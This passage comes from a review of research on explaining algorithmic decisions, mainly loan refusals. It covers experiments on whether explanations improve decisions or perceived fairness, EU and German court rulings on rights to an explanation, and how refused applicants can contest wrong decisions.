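2. An ideal loan officer reads the files and lends only to the first group. The bank makes 950 − 150 = €800 on each of them and nothing on the rest, which averages €400 per applicant.
3. The files are therefore worth €200 per applicant, and no explanation based on them can add more.

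If the weaker group had an 80% chance of repayment instead, lending to everyone would be best with or without the files. An explanation could then help officers understand the model perfectly without earning the bank any extra money.

Next, the researchers see how people decide without the explanation. If the bank's officers already make €370 per applicant, the explanation can add at most €30, and a small experiment would probably not detect a gain that small. After this step, the researchers give people the explanation and measure what changes.

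Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the file and the model's prediction. The software computes the explanation from those two things, so the explanation can rearrange their information but can't add any. Explanations can therefore improve decisions only if people fail to use all the information they already have. The proof also assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows from the start how files relate to outcomes, so it doesn't rule out that an explanation could teach a newcomer how a model behaves.

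In a medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, scoring 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary one and 0.5 for doing nothing. Perfect use of the patients' X-rays and records would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter, so explanations could help somewhat. Similar and contrasting cases contained more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP explanations did, but all of them contained far less than the records themselves, so a doctor who looked only at the explanation would miss most of the relevant information.

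The method helps to interpret a discouraging finding that Guo and colleagues cite. In an analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI, about half of which included explanations, the explanations did not significantly improve decisions overall. The explanations in the bird experiment probably failed, because there was plenty of room for improvement. People who started out wrong and got advice without explanations rejected or missed more than half of the right advice, although they had reference photographs to check it against. It is harder to tell whether the explanations failed in the loan experiment, because nobody calculated how well an ideal reader could have judged the eight requests.

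The calculation requires someone to put a value on each outcome and estimate how informative the files are. It also sets the ceiling too low if staff know things that aren't on file, such as what an applicant said in person about a missed payment.

### Professional fraud analysts

Many experiments use online workers because they are cheap and easy to recruit, but the results may not apply to professionals at work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with three professional fraud analysts and real purchases from a large online shop. The shop's model scores each purchase for risk, and analysts review those that are too risky to approve automatically but not risky enough to decline.

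In an earlier experiment with the same shop and three analysts, Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations made decisions more accurate. But half the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that analysts normally review. The analysts could only approve or decline a purchase, whereas at work they can also pass it to a senior colleague. Jesus and colleagues also counted every mistake equally, whatever the purchase was worth.

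Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real fraud rate and the third option, and measured the money lost through mistakes:

share of revenue lost = sum over mistakes of (weight of the mistake × value of the purchase) ÷ revenue if every decision were right

Approving a fraudulent purchase has weight α, which covers the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking an honest purchase has weight β + δλ, where β is the chance of losing the sale, δ is the chance of losing the customer, and λ is the customer's future value as a multiple of this purchase's value.

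The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. Three conditions used feature attributions from different methods. Two others were placebos, which presented randomly chosen features or useless details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase, as if they were explanations.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
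| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Data, score and useless details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped. On average, analysts lost the shop slightly more money with real explanations than with the score alone, and they took longer. Analysts who saw LIME explanations made the highest share of correct decisions but also lost the most money. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time and catch no fraud.

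The experiment had only three analysts, so it can't rule out that explanations would help others. The conditions with explanations also came last, so practice or boredom could have affected the results. The analysts caught a smaller share of the fraud in every condition with explanations, including the placebos, which could reflect such an effect.

The same professionals took part in both experiments, so the contrast between them shows that the benefit of explanations can disappear when researchers make the task more realistic. It is not a direct test of online workers. But experiments with online workers often simplify the task in similar ways and also use people without the relevant experience, which makes them weak evidence about loan officers. These experiments may be better evidence about loan applicants, who are also untrained and see the explanation for the first time.

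### Why the winners differ

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawshan and colleagues | Weights, rules | Predicting the output | Weights for wine (from memory), rules for mushrooms (in view) |
| Rawshan and colleagues | Weights, rules | Flipping the output | Weights for wine, neither for mushrooms |
| Röber and colleagues | Intervals, single counterfactuals, SHAP, no explanation | Predicting the model's price | None |
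| Röber and colleagues | The same | Estimating the real price with the model's help | Intervals, but only over no explanation |
| Xuan and colleagues | Decision surface, feature list, counterfactual, full structure | Understanding what the explanation states | Decision surface |
| Xuan and colleagues | The same | Recognising what it leaves open | Counterfactual |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | One counterfactual, ranked list | Getting accepted | Neither |
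| Upadhyay and colleagues | Two counterfactuals, ranked list | Getting accepted | Two counterfactuals |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | One or two counterfactuals, ranked list | Speed when the timetable clashed | Ranked list |
| Cau and Spano | Similar cases, SHAP, rules, counterfactuals, prediction alone, no model | Correct loan decisions | None |
| Casolin and colleagues | Similar images, highlighting, both, advice alone | Accepting right advice | Similar images, but only over highlighting |
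| Casolin and colleagues | The same | Rejecting wrong advice | Advice alone, over similar images |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Three kinds of attribution, placebos, score alone | Revenue lost | None |

In experiments, people tend to do best with an explanation that contains the answer to the researchers' question. A decision surface shows what the model decides at each point, so people who see one do well when asked about a given point. Each counterfactual describes changes that would get an applicant accepted, so people shown two can succeed by copying either one. The choice of task therefore partly determines which explanation does best, and someone choosing an explanation for applicants should look for experiments whose task resembles what applicants have to do.

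Explanations did less well when the answer depended on a fact outside the model, such as the college timetable, the true species of a bird or the honesty of a shopper. An explanation of the model gives only indirect information about such facts. A fraud analyst can see from an attribution that a foreign address raised the risk score, but still has to work out whether the customer is on holiday.

How helpful an explanation appears also depends on the comparison group. It is easier to show that a counterfactual helps when the other participants learn only that the model's decision was negative than when they also see its confidence, get feedback after every case or have years of experience. Some studies leave out the necessary comparison. In a trial that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise, five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen better with a model and its explanations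 than without either. None of them used the model without explanations, so the prediction alone may have produced the whole improvement.

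## Which explanations affected people find fair and sufficient

A refused loan applicant may care more about whether the bank treated her fairly and told her enough than about predicting what its model will do next, which she may never need to do. Researchers usually study this by asking people to rate explanations, which measures how satisfied they feel. Participants nearly always imagine a refusal or judge somebody else's, so their ratings are only a guide to how people feel when they are refused a real loan.

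People can think a decision was fair even when it goes against them. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) take four kinds of justice from psychology. Procedural justice concerns how the decision was made, and distributive justice concerns who got what and whether they deserved it. Informational justice concerns whether the explanation was candid and thorough, and interactional justice concerns whether the decision-maker showed respect. When humans make the decisions, a thorough explanation helps people judge the procedure, and those who think the procedure was fair are more likely to accept the outcome as fair. Binns and colleagues asked whether this also holds for decisions made by algorithms.

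### Four explanations of the same refusal

They wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, froze a bank account, or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight. Each case came with one of four styles of explanation or with none. For the invented bank, the four styles might look like this:

| Style | What the applicant might read |
|---|---|
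| Input influence | Income +6, open loans −3, years in job +2 |
| Sensitivity | With €15,000 more income, you would have got the loan. With one loan fewer, you would have got it. |
| Case-based | An earlier borrower with €32,000, one open loan and two years in the job did not repay. |
| Demographic | 30% of earlier borrowers with incomes below €35,000 did not repay. |

An input influence explanation is a feature attribution, and a sensitivity explanation is a set of counterfactuals, one for each feature. A case-based explanation describes what a similar person later did, not how the company treated them. In one example, a driver named Sarah is not offered the cheapest insurance price and learns that Claire, a similar customer, had an accident the following year.

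In the larger of two online experiments, 325 people in Britain each judged 12 cases, seeing either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. They rated whether they understood the process, whether the factors were appropriate, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style of explanation made no significant difference except to ratings of the factors and, for loans only, of the process.

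In the other experiment, 65 people saw one person receive bad news from four lenders or four insurers, each with a different style of explanation. This time the style affected the ratings, and case-based explanations did worst. People consistently rated them lower than sensitivity explanations on the fairness of the process and the choice of factors. For loans, they also thought the outcome was less deserved when the explanation was case-based.

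The first experiment is weak evidence that explanation style doesn't matter to an applicant. Its participants each saw only one style, as an applicant usually does when she gets one letter from one bank, but they saw it up to 12 times. Binns and colleagues suspect that they stopped noticing the style and paid attention to the details of each case instead. An applicant reading her only refusal letter has had no chance to get used to the style.

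People who felt they understood a decision were somewhat more likely to call the process fair (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between calling the process fair and thinking the outcome was deserved was much stronger, at 0.69. These figures don't show that understanding makes a decision seem fair, because people who already agree with a decision may be quicker to say they understand it.

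### What people ask when they think aloud

Before the online experiments, Binns and colleagues had 19 people talk through 15 cases each in a laboratory. Many of their comments were about whether the computer had considered the right things, rather than how it worked. One participant wanted the lender to look at the applicant's credit score. Another pointed out that nobody knew why an earlier borrower had failed to repay, and that he might have become terminally ill. Others missed having a person to negotiate with.

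Participants had different complaints about each style of explanation. They objected to case-based explanations because one person's failure doesn't mean a similar person will fail. One participant dismissed the percentage of women with frozen accounts as "no information you can do anything with". Exact figures could look arbitrary, and one participant thought deducting seven points for existing debts was out of proportion. Another was more positive about sensitivity explanations and liked that the lender had offered the applicant alternatives.

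A feature attribution isn't enough to answer most of these questions. The applicant to the invented bank can see that her loan lowered her score by three points, but if she asks why three and not one, the bank has to tell her about its past borrowers and how much risk it is willing to take. If she asks why the bank ignored her savings, it has to defend its choice of features. She is asking the bank to justify its model, which even a perfectly faithful description of the model would not do.

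A few participants doubted that fairness applied to a computer, because it only does what people tell it to. Others thought it unfair to judge anyone by what similar people had done. No style of explanation is likely to satisfy someone who objects to using statistics at all.

### When an explanation exposes an unfair model

Binns and colleagues made up their explanations, so a low rating could not reflect a fault in a real model. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) automatically generated explanations in the same four styles from a model that predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. They trained one version on the original records, which are known to be racially biased, and another on records adjusted to reduce the bias. For 23 people in the test data, changing only their race reversed the first version's prediction.

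In the study, 160 online workers in the United States each judged six defendants, two of them from the group whose predictions depended on race. Participants first made their own prediction, then saw the software's prediction with one style of explanation, and rated the fairness of the software's method from 1 to 7. They rated the adjusted model as fairer than the original, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others, so their ratings reflected a real fault.

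Explanations of a single case exposed the fault better than descriptions of the whole model. For example, the sensitivity explanation stated that a defendant named Iliana would have got the opposite prediction if she had been white. The input-influence explanation for the same defendant marked her race with a single plus sign, alongside the signs for her age, charge and record, so a reader would have had to work out that her race had changed the prediction.

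But sensitivity explanations lowered the fairness ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of the participants considered using race fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. When an explanation reveals that a decision depended on race, readers judge that by their own standards. If a bank tested its letters only for how fair they seemed, the result would therefore partly depend on whom it asked.

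Case-based explanations again seemed the least fair, although the differences from input influence and demographic explanations fell just short of statistical significance. Each participant saw only one style, so the result can't be due to comparing styles side by side. Some participants thought there were too few matching cases or that the outcomes were too evenly split. One objected that only 22 people had matched the defendant and that barely more than half had reoffended.

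That objection was reasonable, because when Dodge and colleagues checked the test data, they found that for 16% of people, most of those with identical features had done the opposite of what the model predicted. For another 24%, the split was close to even. The model was right only about two-thirds of the time, and the case-based explanations showed this weakness, while a list of plus and minus signs hid it. A lender that chose the explanation style rated fairest might therefore choose the one that best hides how uncertain its decisions are.

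### Reasons for public decisions

Public authorities often have to give reasons for their decisions, whether an official or a computer makes them. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested how much the reasons matter, using 4,250 people chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place near home, and a student applying for a master's degree. They then read the authority's decision, which carried either an official's signature or a statement that the process was fully automated.

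The letters came in five versions. The mother's could contain:

- only the refusal
- an empty reason, that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations
- the general rule, that places depend on capacity at the centres parents choose
- the rule and a causal reason, that her chosen centres had no places left
- the rule and a counterfactual, that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

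Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average of the two ratings, compared with giving no reason.

| Reason | Official decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal | +0.82 | +1.22 |

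People rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones in every version. The gap was more than 0.47 points with no reason, an empty reason or a general rule, but only 0.17 with a causal reason and 0.21 with a counterfactual. Henning and Langenbach estimate that an automated refusal with a causal reason scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's refusal with no reason. An authority concerned about how people will receive automated decisions may gain more by explaining them properly than by having an official sign them.

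Causal and counterfactual reasons did not differ significantly overall. Henning and Langenbach had modelled their explanations on those of drink-driving limits by Warren and colleagues, who found that people were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals. In the daycare case, however, the causal reason did better, perhaps because the counterfactual suggested that the mother should have given up her one request, a place within walking distance. A loan applicant might react the same way to being told that she would have got the money if she had asked for less.

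Henning and Langenbach's results are consistent with the finding that style matters little when people see only one explanation. Their causal and counterfactual letters differed in style, but both dealt with the applicant's own case. The general rule, which did not address that case, scored much lower. They also had more than 400 people in each group, compared with 65 in the earlier British experiment, so they could detect smaller differences. However, they wrote the reasons themselves, in one or two sentences. For a real model with hundreds of features, there might not be a reason that is both that short and true.

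Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found similar effects in a study of court rulings. According to a November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, they asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with AI assistance. Some participants were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

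| Rating out of 7 | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute the increase in trust to people feeling that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor and accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. That estimate can't fully separate respect from trust, because a letter that makes a good impression could raise both ratings. But if it is roughly right, much of the benefit came from the court taking the trouble to explain.

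Both kinds of explanation reduced the intention to appeal by nearly a point, although a general account of how an AI works doesn't show whether this ruling was correct. The press release presents the reduction as a benefit for courts, but it would benefit the losing side only if the ruling was right.

### How much detail seems enough

Miller's review of everyday explanation found that people normally mention one or two causes, so designers often assume that shorter is better. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues tested this assumption in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, using 280 people and a small neural network that rated credit risks. They compared plain reasons ("because"), counterfactuals ("if") and a more complicated form that also mentioned a change that would not have been enough ("even if"). Each explanation named one to three features.

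In preliminary results from Liedeker and colleagues, fewer than 75% of participants found explanations with a single feature understandable, compared with more than 80% for those with two or three. Explanations with two features did slightly better than those with three. Counterfactuals seemed a little more understandable than plain reasons or the complicated form. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people value a medium level of complexity most.

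Ratings of sufficiency, however, kept rising with the number of features. About 35% of participants thought one feature gave enough detail, compared with 50% for two and 60% for three. The experiment didn't test explanations with more than three features, so it's unclear where the increase would stop.

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked Americans to choose between pairs of explanations on behalf of a fictional consumer. In two studies, the first with 216 people and the second with 960, participants generally preferred explanations with six features to those with three, except for refusals of small loans, where the difference was not significant. For loans, they also preferred specific facts to broad categories.

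The second study included approvals as well as refusals. After an approval, people preferred a ranked list of the features that had mattered over a counterfactual describing how the consumer could have lost the loan. Ramon and colleagues correctly expected counterfactuals to be more popular after a refusal than after an approval, because they then describe a good outcome. But even after a refusal, neither format was significantly more popular than the other, which is weak support for the common assumption that refused applicants want counterfactuals.

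We can't infer from these results how many features an explanation should include, because participants judged whether the detail was sufficient without having to use it. One feature may be enough for an applicant who only wants to know why the bank turned them down, but someone who suspects an error needs every figure the bank used.

### Reasons that please without being good

The empty reason in the German letters contained no information, since every public authority is supposed to follow the applicable regulations. Yet it raised fairness ratings about half as much as a causal reason when an official made the decision, and about a quarter as much when a computer did. In the university case, people who read an official's refusal rated the empty reason fairer than the general rule and no less fair than the individual reasons. Likewise, in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues,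 people were as satisfied with explanations that only restated the answer as with ones they could learn from.

However, automated decisions trailed human ones by at least as much with an empty reason as with no reason. People therefore noticed some of the difference between a real reason and an empty one, particularly when they knew a computer had decided.

More information can also create a false sense of understanding. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge five credit decisions by an algorithm that sometimes made mistakes. Participants could accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers. One group saw an overview of the data available to the algorithm. Others learned which features had mattered. The rest got parts of both explanations,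 and one of these groups also got the exact rule.

Participants who learned more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but on average they were worse at judging them. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may overlook an error in a longer explanation because they have more to search through. They also suggest that a description of the algorithm's logic may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether the logic makes sense.

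This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something, such as how a zip works, until they have to explain it. The researchers in the credit experiment used a simplified algorithm and counted a decision as correct when it matched their own predictions of who would fall behind on payments. That affects how many answers counted as right, but it doesn't explain why confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions.

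Expert knowledge doesn't reliably protect people from misleading explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, designed explanations that closely matched a model's decisions but did not accurately reflect its biases. Their study showed that such explanations could manipulate people who knew the subject into trusting a problematic model.

This could happen in lending. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and its model refuses the 100 who were born abroad. Of those 100, 95 live in the same district, along with five applicants born in the country. The bank could describe its model as refusing everyone from that district. This description would match the model's decisions 99% of the time. It would be wrong only about the five people born abroad who live elsewhere and the five locals who live in the district. A reader would have no reason to suspect that the model depended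 on country of birth.

### What a feeling of fairness is worth

One conclusion is that people's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is true or useful. People rated letters with empty reasons higher than letters with no reasons, and were more confident when they judged worse. On this view, a lender that uses questionnaires to choose explanations will end up with ones that are pleasant to read. Binns and colleagues also warn that a style of explanation might make decisions seem more just by exploiting people's biases, which would be manipulation even if everyone were happy with the result.

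Participants in the Florida experiment rated a biased model as less fair, and were most critical when an explanation stated outright that a prediction depended on race. But they could react only to what the explanation disclosed. If it had instead named a stand-in for race, such as a district, they might have rated the same model much better. Fairness ratings are therefore more informative once somebody with access to the model has confirmed that the explanation includes the factors that mattered to the prediction.

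Another view is that giving people reasons is valuable in itself, even if they understand the model no better afterwards. Some theories of procedural justice hold that an authority owes people reasons because they can judge those reasons and answer back. Others emphasise that giving reasons treats the person as a member of the community whose objections count. The importance of respect in the court study fits this view. So does the finding that some participants in the British laboratory study found automated decisions impersonal and missed the chance to negotiate.

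On this second view, an explanation shows respect only if it is true in at least the parts that mattered to the decision. An empty reason is easy to give and also makes people feel better treated. But if the invented bank blames the applicant's income when the real cause was her country of birth, it has not treated her as someone who can judge its reasons, however satisfied she is with the letter. Lenders and courts therefore still have to check what they tell people.

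The two views differ more over a true explanation that the recipient can't use or fully follow. The bank might as well not send it if only understanding matters, but should send it anyway if reasons also matter as a sign of respect. The recipient may then be able to show it to somebody who can follow it.

Researchers could use questionnaires to distinguish good explanations from merely soothing ones by varying whether the decision was right. They could repeat the court study with two groups of imagined litigants, one that lost because of an error that a good explanation would reveal and one that rightly lost. A good explanation would make the first group more likely to appeal and the second less likely. An explanation that made both groups equally less likely to appeal would help only the court.

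## Whether an explanation lets a refused person contest the decision

An applicant whom a bank has wrongly refused needs to find the mistake and get the bank to correct it. For this purpose, an explanation satisfies her if it gives her grounds for reversing the decision. The evidence comes mostly from court rulings, proofs and philosophical argument. One exception is the British credit experiment, in which people could challenge an algorithm's decisions for money. Those who learned more about the algorithm's inner workings were worse at judging its decisions.

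### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. Where it allows them, Article 22 gives people the right to have a human step in, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't specify what they need to know to do so, but other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

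An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which of their personal data it used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly what a counterfactual explanation does.

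The standard requires a concise and intelligible explanation, so handing over the algorithm does not meet it. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much of it the customer may see.

The firm that calculates a credit score is often not the one that refuses the customer. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau's score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. German courts then had to decide how heavily the lender must rely on the score. The higher regional court in Nuremberg held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that it is not enough that the score might influence the lender's decision.

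Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered this question in four judgments of 21 October 2026 about SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. SCHUFA had already sent the four claimants the data it held on them and a table of their recent scores. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the tables included the estimated probability that the person would meet their obligations and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults. The claimants also wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores.

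News reports differed over who had won. n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) led with the court overturning the earlier judgments, while Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, emphasised the reasoning. Both are accurate. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must hear the cases again. But where a score was decisive in whether a business accepted a customer, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and the relative weight of those ratings. It can't refuse just by calling its method a business secret. The judges doubted whether this right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

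Schebitz concludes that the ruling brings clarity but also higher hurdles for consumers. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (roughly, "transparency only once it hurts"), warns that it sets a dangerous course, even though SCHUFA is already replacing the model. The right to an explanation depends on how heavily a lender relied on the score, which a refused applicant usually can't see. The judges eased this problem somewhat by naming, as Rijo reports, six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers.

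A newer EU law avoids much of that argument. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and how it affected the decision. They can also express their point of view and request a review.

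Article 86 of the EU's AI Act grants a similar right for other decisions, such as hiring. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act must list the system as high-risk, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but delaying the rules that define high-risk systems could leave it with no systems to cover.

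Loan applicants may not need Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which grants a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. Górski (2026) therefore argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive replaces Article 86 for credit scoring.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require lenders to tell refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that lenders must do this even if their algorithms are too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not from the guidance.

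### Good advice after a wrong refusal

Suppose the applicant to the invented bank had repaid her loan before she applied, but the bank never updated its records. The model still subtracted 3 points for the loan, so the bank refused her. Her correct score was 8, with 6 points for her income and 2 for her time in the job, and the bank should have approved her.

| What the bank tells her | What she would probably do |
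|---|---|
| SHAP attributions: income −2, open loans 0, years in job −2 | Ignore the loan |
| Closest counterfactual: three more years in the job | Wait three years |
| Another counterfactual: one open loan fewer | Notice the mistake |
| The nearest past applicant, Ana, who also had one open loan | Possibly notice, if she compares the files line by line |
| The data on file: €30,000, one open loan, two years in the job | Notice the mistake |

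The attribution of 0 is correct for the file the bank used, because the average applicant also has one loan, but it hides the error that led the bank to refuse her. The closest counterfactual is also correct, but following it would mean waiting three years to get a loan she qualifies for today. The most useful item in the table doesn't explain the model, so the EU court's requirement that people can tell which of their data a firm used may help her more than its suggestion about counterfactuals.

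*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) attributes such failures to the different purposes of recourse and contesting. Recourse assumes that the past decision was sound, and the bank and the applicant cooperate because both want her next application to succeed. Contesting is adversarial because the applicant suspects a mistake and the bank may prefer that she doesn't find one, since the bank could lose customers' trust or face a claim for damages.

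They distinguish both from justifying the use of a model for the whole population. That is a job for experts, and the institution has to show that the model is reliable. When someone contests a single decision, the affected person, usually a layperson, has to find the error.

### What makes a decision wrong

A bank could reject a complaint by answering that its model worked exactly as intended. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore define a wrong decision by the decision-maker's own aims. They write y = 1 if a person would repay and y = 0 if not, and distinguish three decisions, where 1 means approval:

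- the decision that matches the real outcome: d* = y
- the decision that the person's true features warrant: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise
- the decision the bank actually makes: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here p(x) is the true share of people with features x who repay, and τ (tau) is the lowest chance of repayment the bank will accept. The bank has only the model's estimate of p(x), written p̂, and the features on file, x̃, which may differ from the true features.

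A decision is "normatively" wrong if it doesn't match the outcome, and "epistemically" wrong if it doesn't match what the person's true features warrant. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people with a certain file would repay, and the bank lends only when the chance of repayment is above 75%. If it refuses all 100, every refusal is epistemically correct, but 70 of them are normatively wrong. To contest her refusal successfully, someone among the 70 has to show that she differs from the other people with her file, because the bank didn't miscalculate.

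This approach is useful because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank is more likely to listen to an argument based on its own goals. But the approach leaves out challenges to the goals themselves. A student accused of using AI in an exam might argue that schools shouldn't punish this, and a refused applicant might argue that 75% is too strict.

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank what an affected person might be able to show, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

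| What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|
| The decision doesn't match the real outcome | Relevant evidence that the model didn't consider |
| The decision doesn't match the person's true features | Wrong data on file, or equally good models that disagree |
| Some similar file gets the wrong decision | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| The estimated chance of repayment is off for some similar file | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

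### Why an error nearby is not enough

Many researchers have hoped that applicants could contest decisions by comparing ordinary explanations with common sense, because a conflict between the two would reveal a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues prove what such a conflict shows in three cases, assuming each time that common sense is right.

The first rule of thumb is that very similar people should get the same decision. Suppose an applicant learns from a counterfactual that she would have got the loan with €100 more income. By this rule, the bank is wrong about either her or an otherwise identical applicant who earns €100 more, but the mistake might be approving the richer applicant. A sharp line is also sometimes justified, as between applicants aged 17 and 18, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

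Another rule is that a change for the better, such as asking for a smaller loan, shouldn't lower someone's chances of approval. LIME, which approximates the model near the applicant with a weighted sum, might show that asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely. If LIME's average squared error is smaller than the variance in its weighted sum that comes from the loan amount, this proves that some of the model's estimates near the applicant are wrong. Otherwise, the odd weight could come from the approximation. Even if some estimates are wrong, the decisions may all be right. If the model estimates a 50% chance of repayment and the true chance is 60%, a bank with a threshold of 75% should refuse either way.

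The third rule is that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. Anchors, a 2018 method by the researchers who created LIME, searches for a short condition under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. At the invented bank, it might find that the model refuses almost all nearby applicants with at least one loan and no more than €30,000. Suppose the model refuses 95% of the nearby applicants who meet this condition, and 20% of all nearby applicants meet both the condition and a sound rule for approval. At most 5% of all nearby applicants can meet the condition and still be approved, so the model must wrongly refuse at least 15%, though this calculation doesn't identify which ones.

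Most models make mistakes somewhere, so an error on a similar case is weak grounds for reversing a particular decision. And if a rule of thumb is wrong, a model's conflict with it isn't evidence of an error. For instance, a high salary may not be reason enough to lend to someone with large debts.

Whether this makes explanations useless for contesting a decision depends on how much they have to prove. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A strange counterfactual could justify asking a loan officer to look at the file again, even though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

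### Wrong data, disagreeing models and missing evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think warrant reversal. The simplest is proof that the data on file is wrong. Suppose an applicant's file lists a loan as unpaid. If she can prove that she repaid it, and the model would have approved her with the correct record, the bank can keep refusing her only by doubting its own model. Much of a bank's data comes from sources an applicant never sees. A lender may have an outdated employment record or a court judgment against someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to show people their data and let them run a limited number of altered versions through the model.

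Their next kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models give the same person different decisions. Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, including some that are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose the bank repeats its whole development process 100 times with different choices, and gets 100 models that perform about equally well. If 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve her, then:

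chance that a randomly chosen model decides wrongly ≥ the smaller of the two shares = 40%

This is because her features can warrant only one of the two decisions, so either the 60 models that refuse her or the 40 that approve her are wrong. The proof assumes the data on file are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the bank has no better grounds for refusing her than for approving her unless it has a good reason to prefer the model it happened to use.

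The 40% is the risk of error before the bank picks a model, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If people with her features are bad risks, all 60 refusals are right. A bank that reversed every such refusal would also lend to many people most of its models reject. An even split therefore seems a better reason for human review than for automatic approval. The split would still be worth disclosing, because an applicant refused by all 100 models is in a very different position from one refused by 51, and a normal refusal letter doesn't show which she is.

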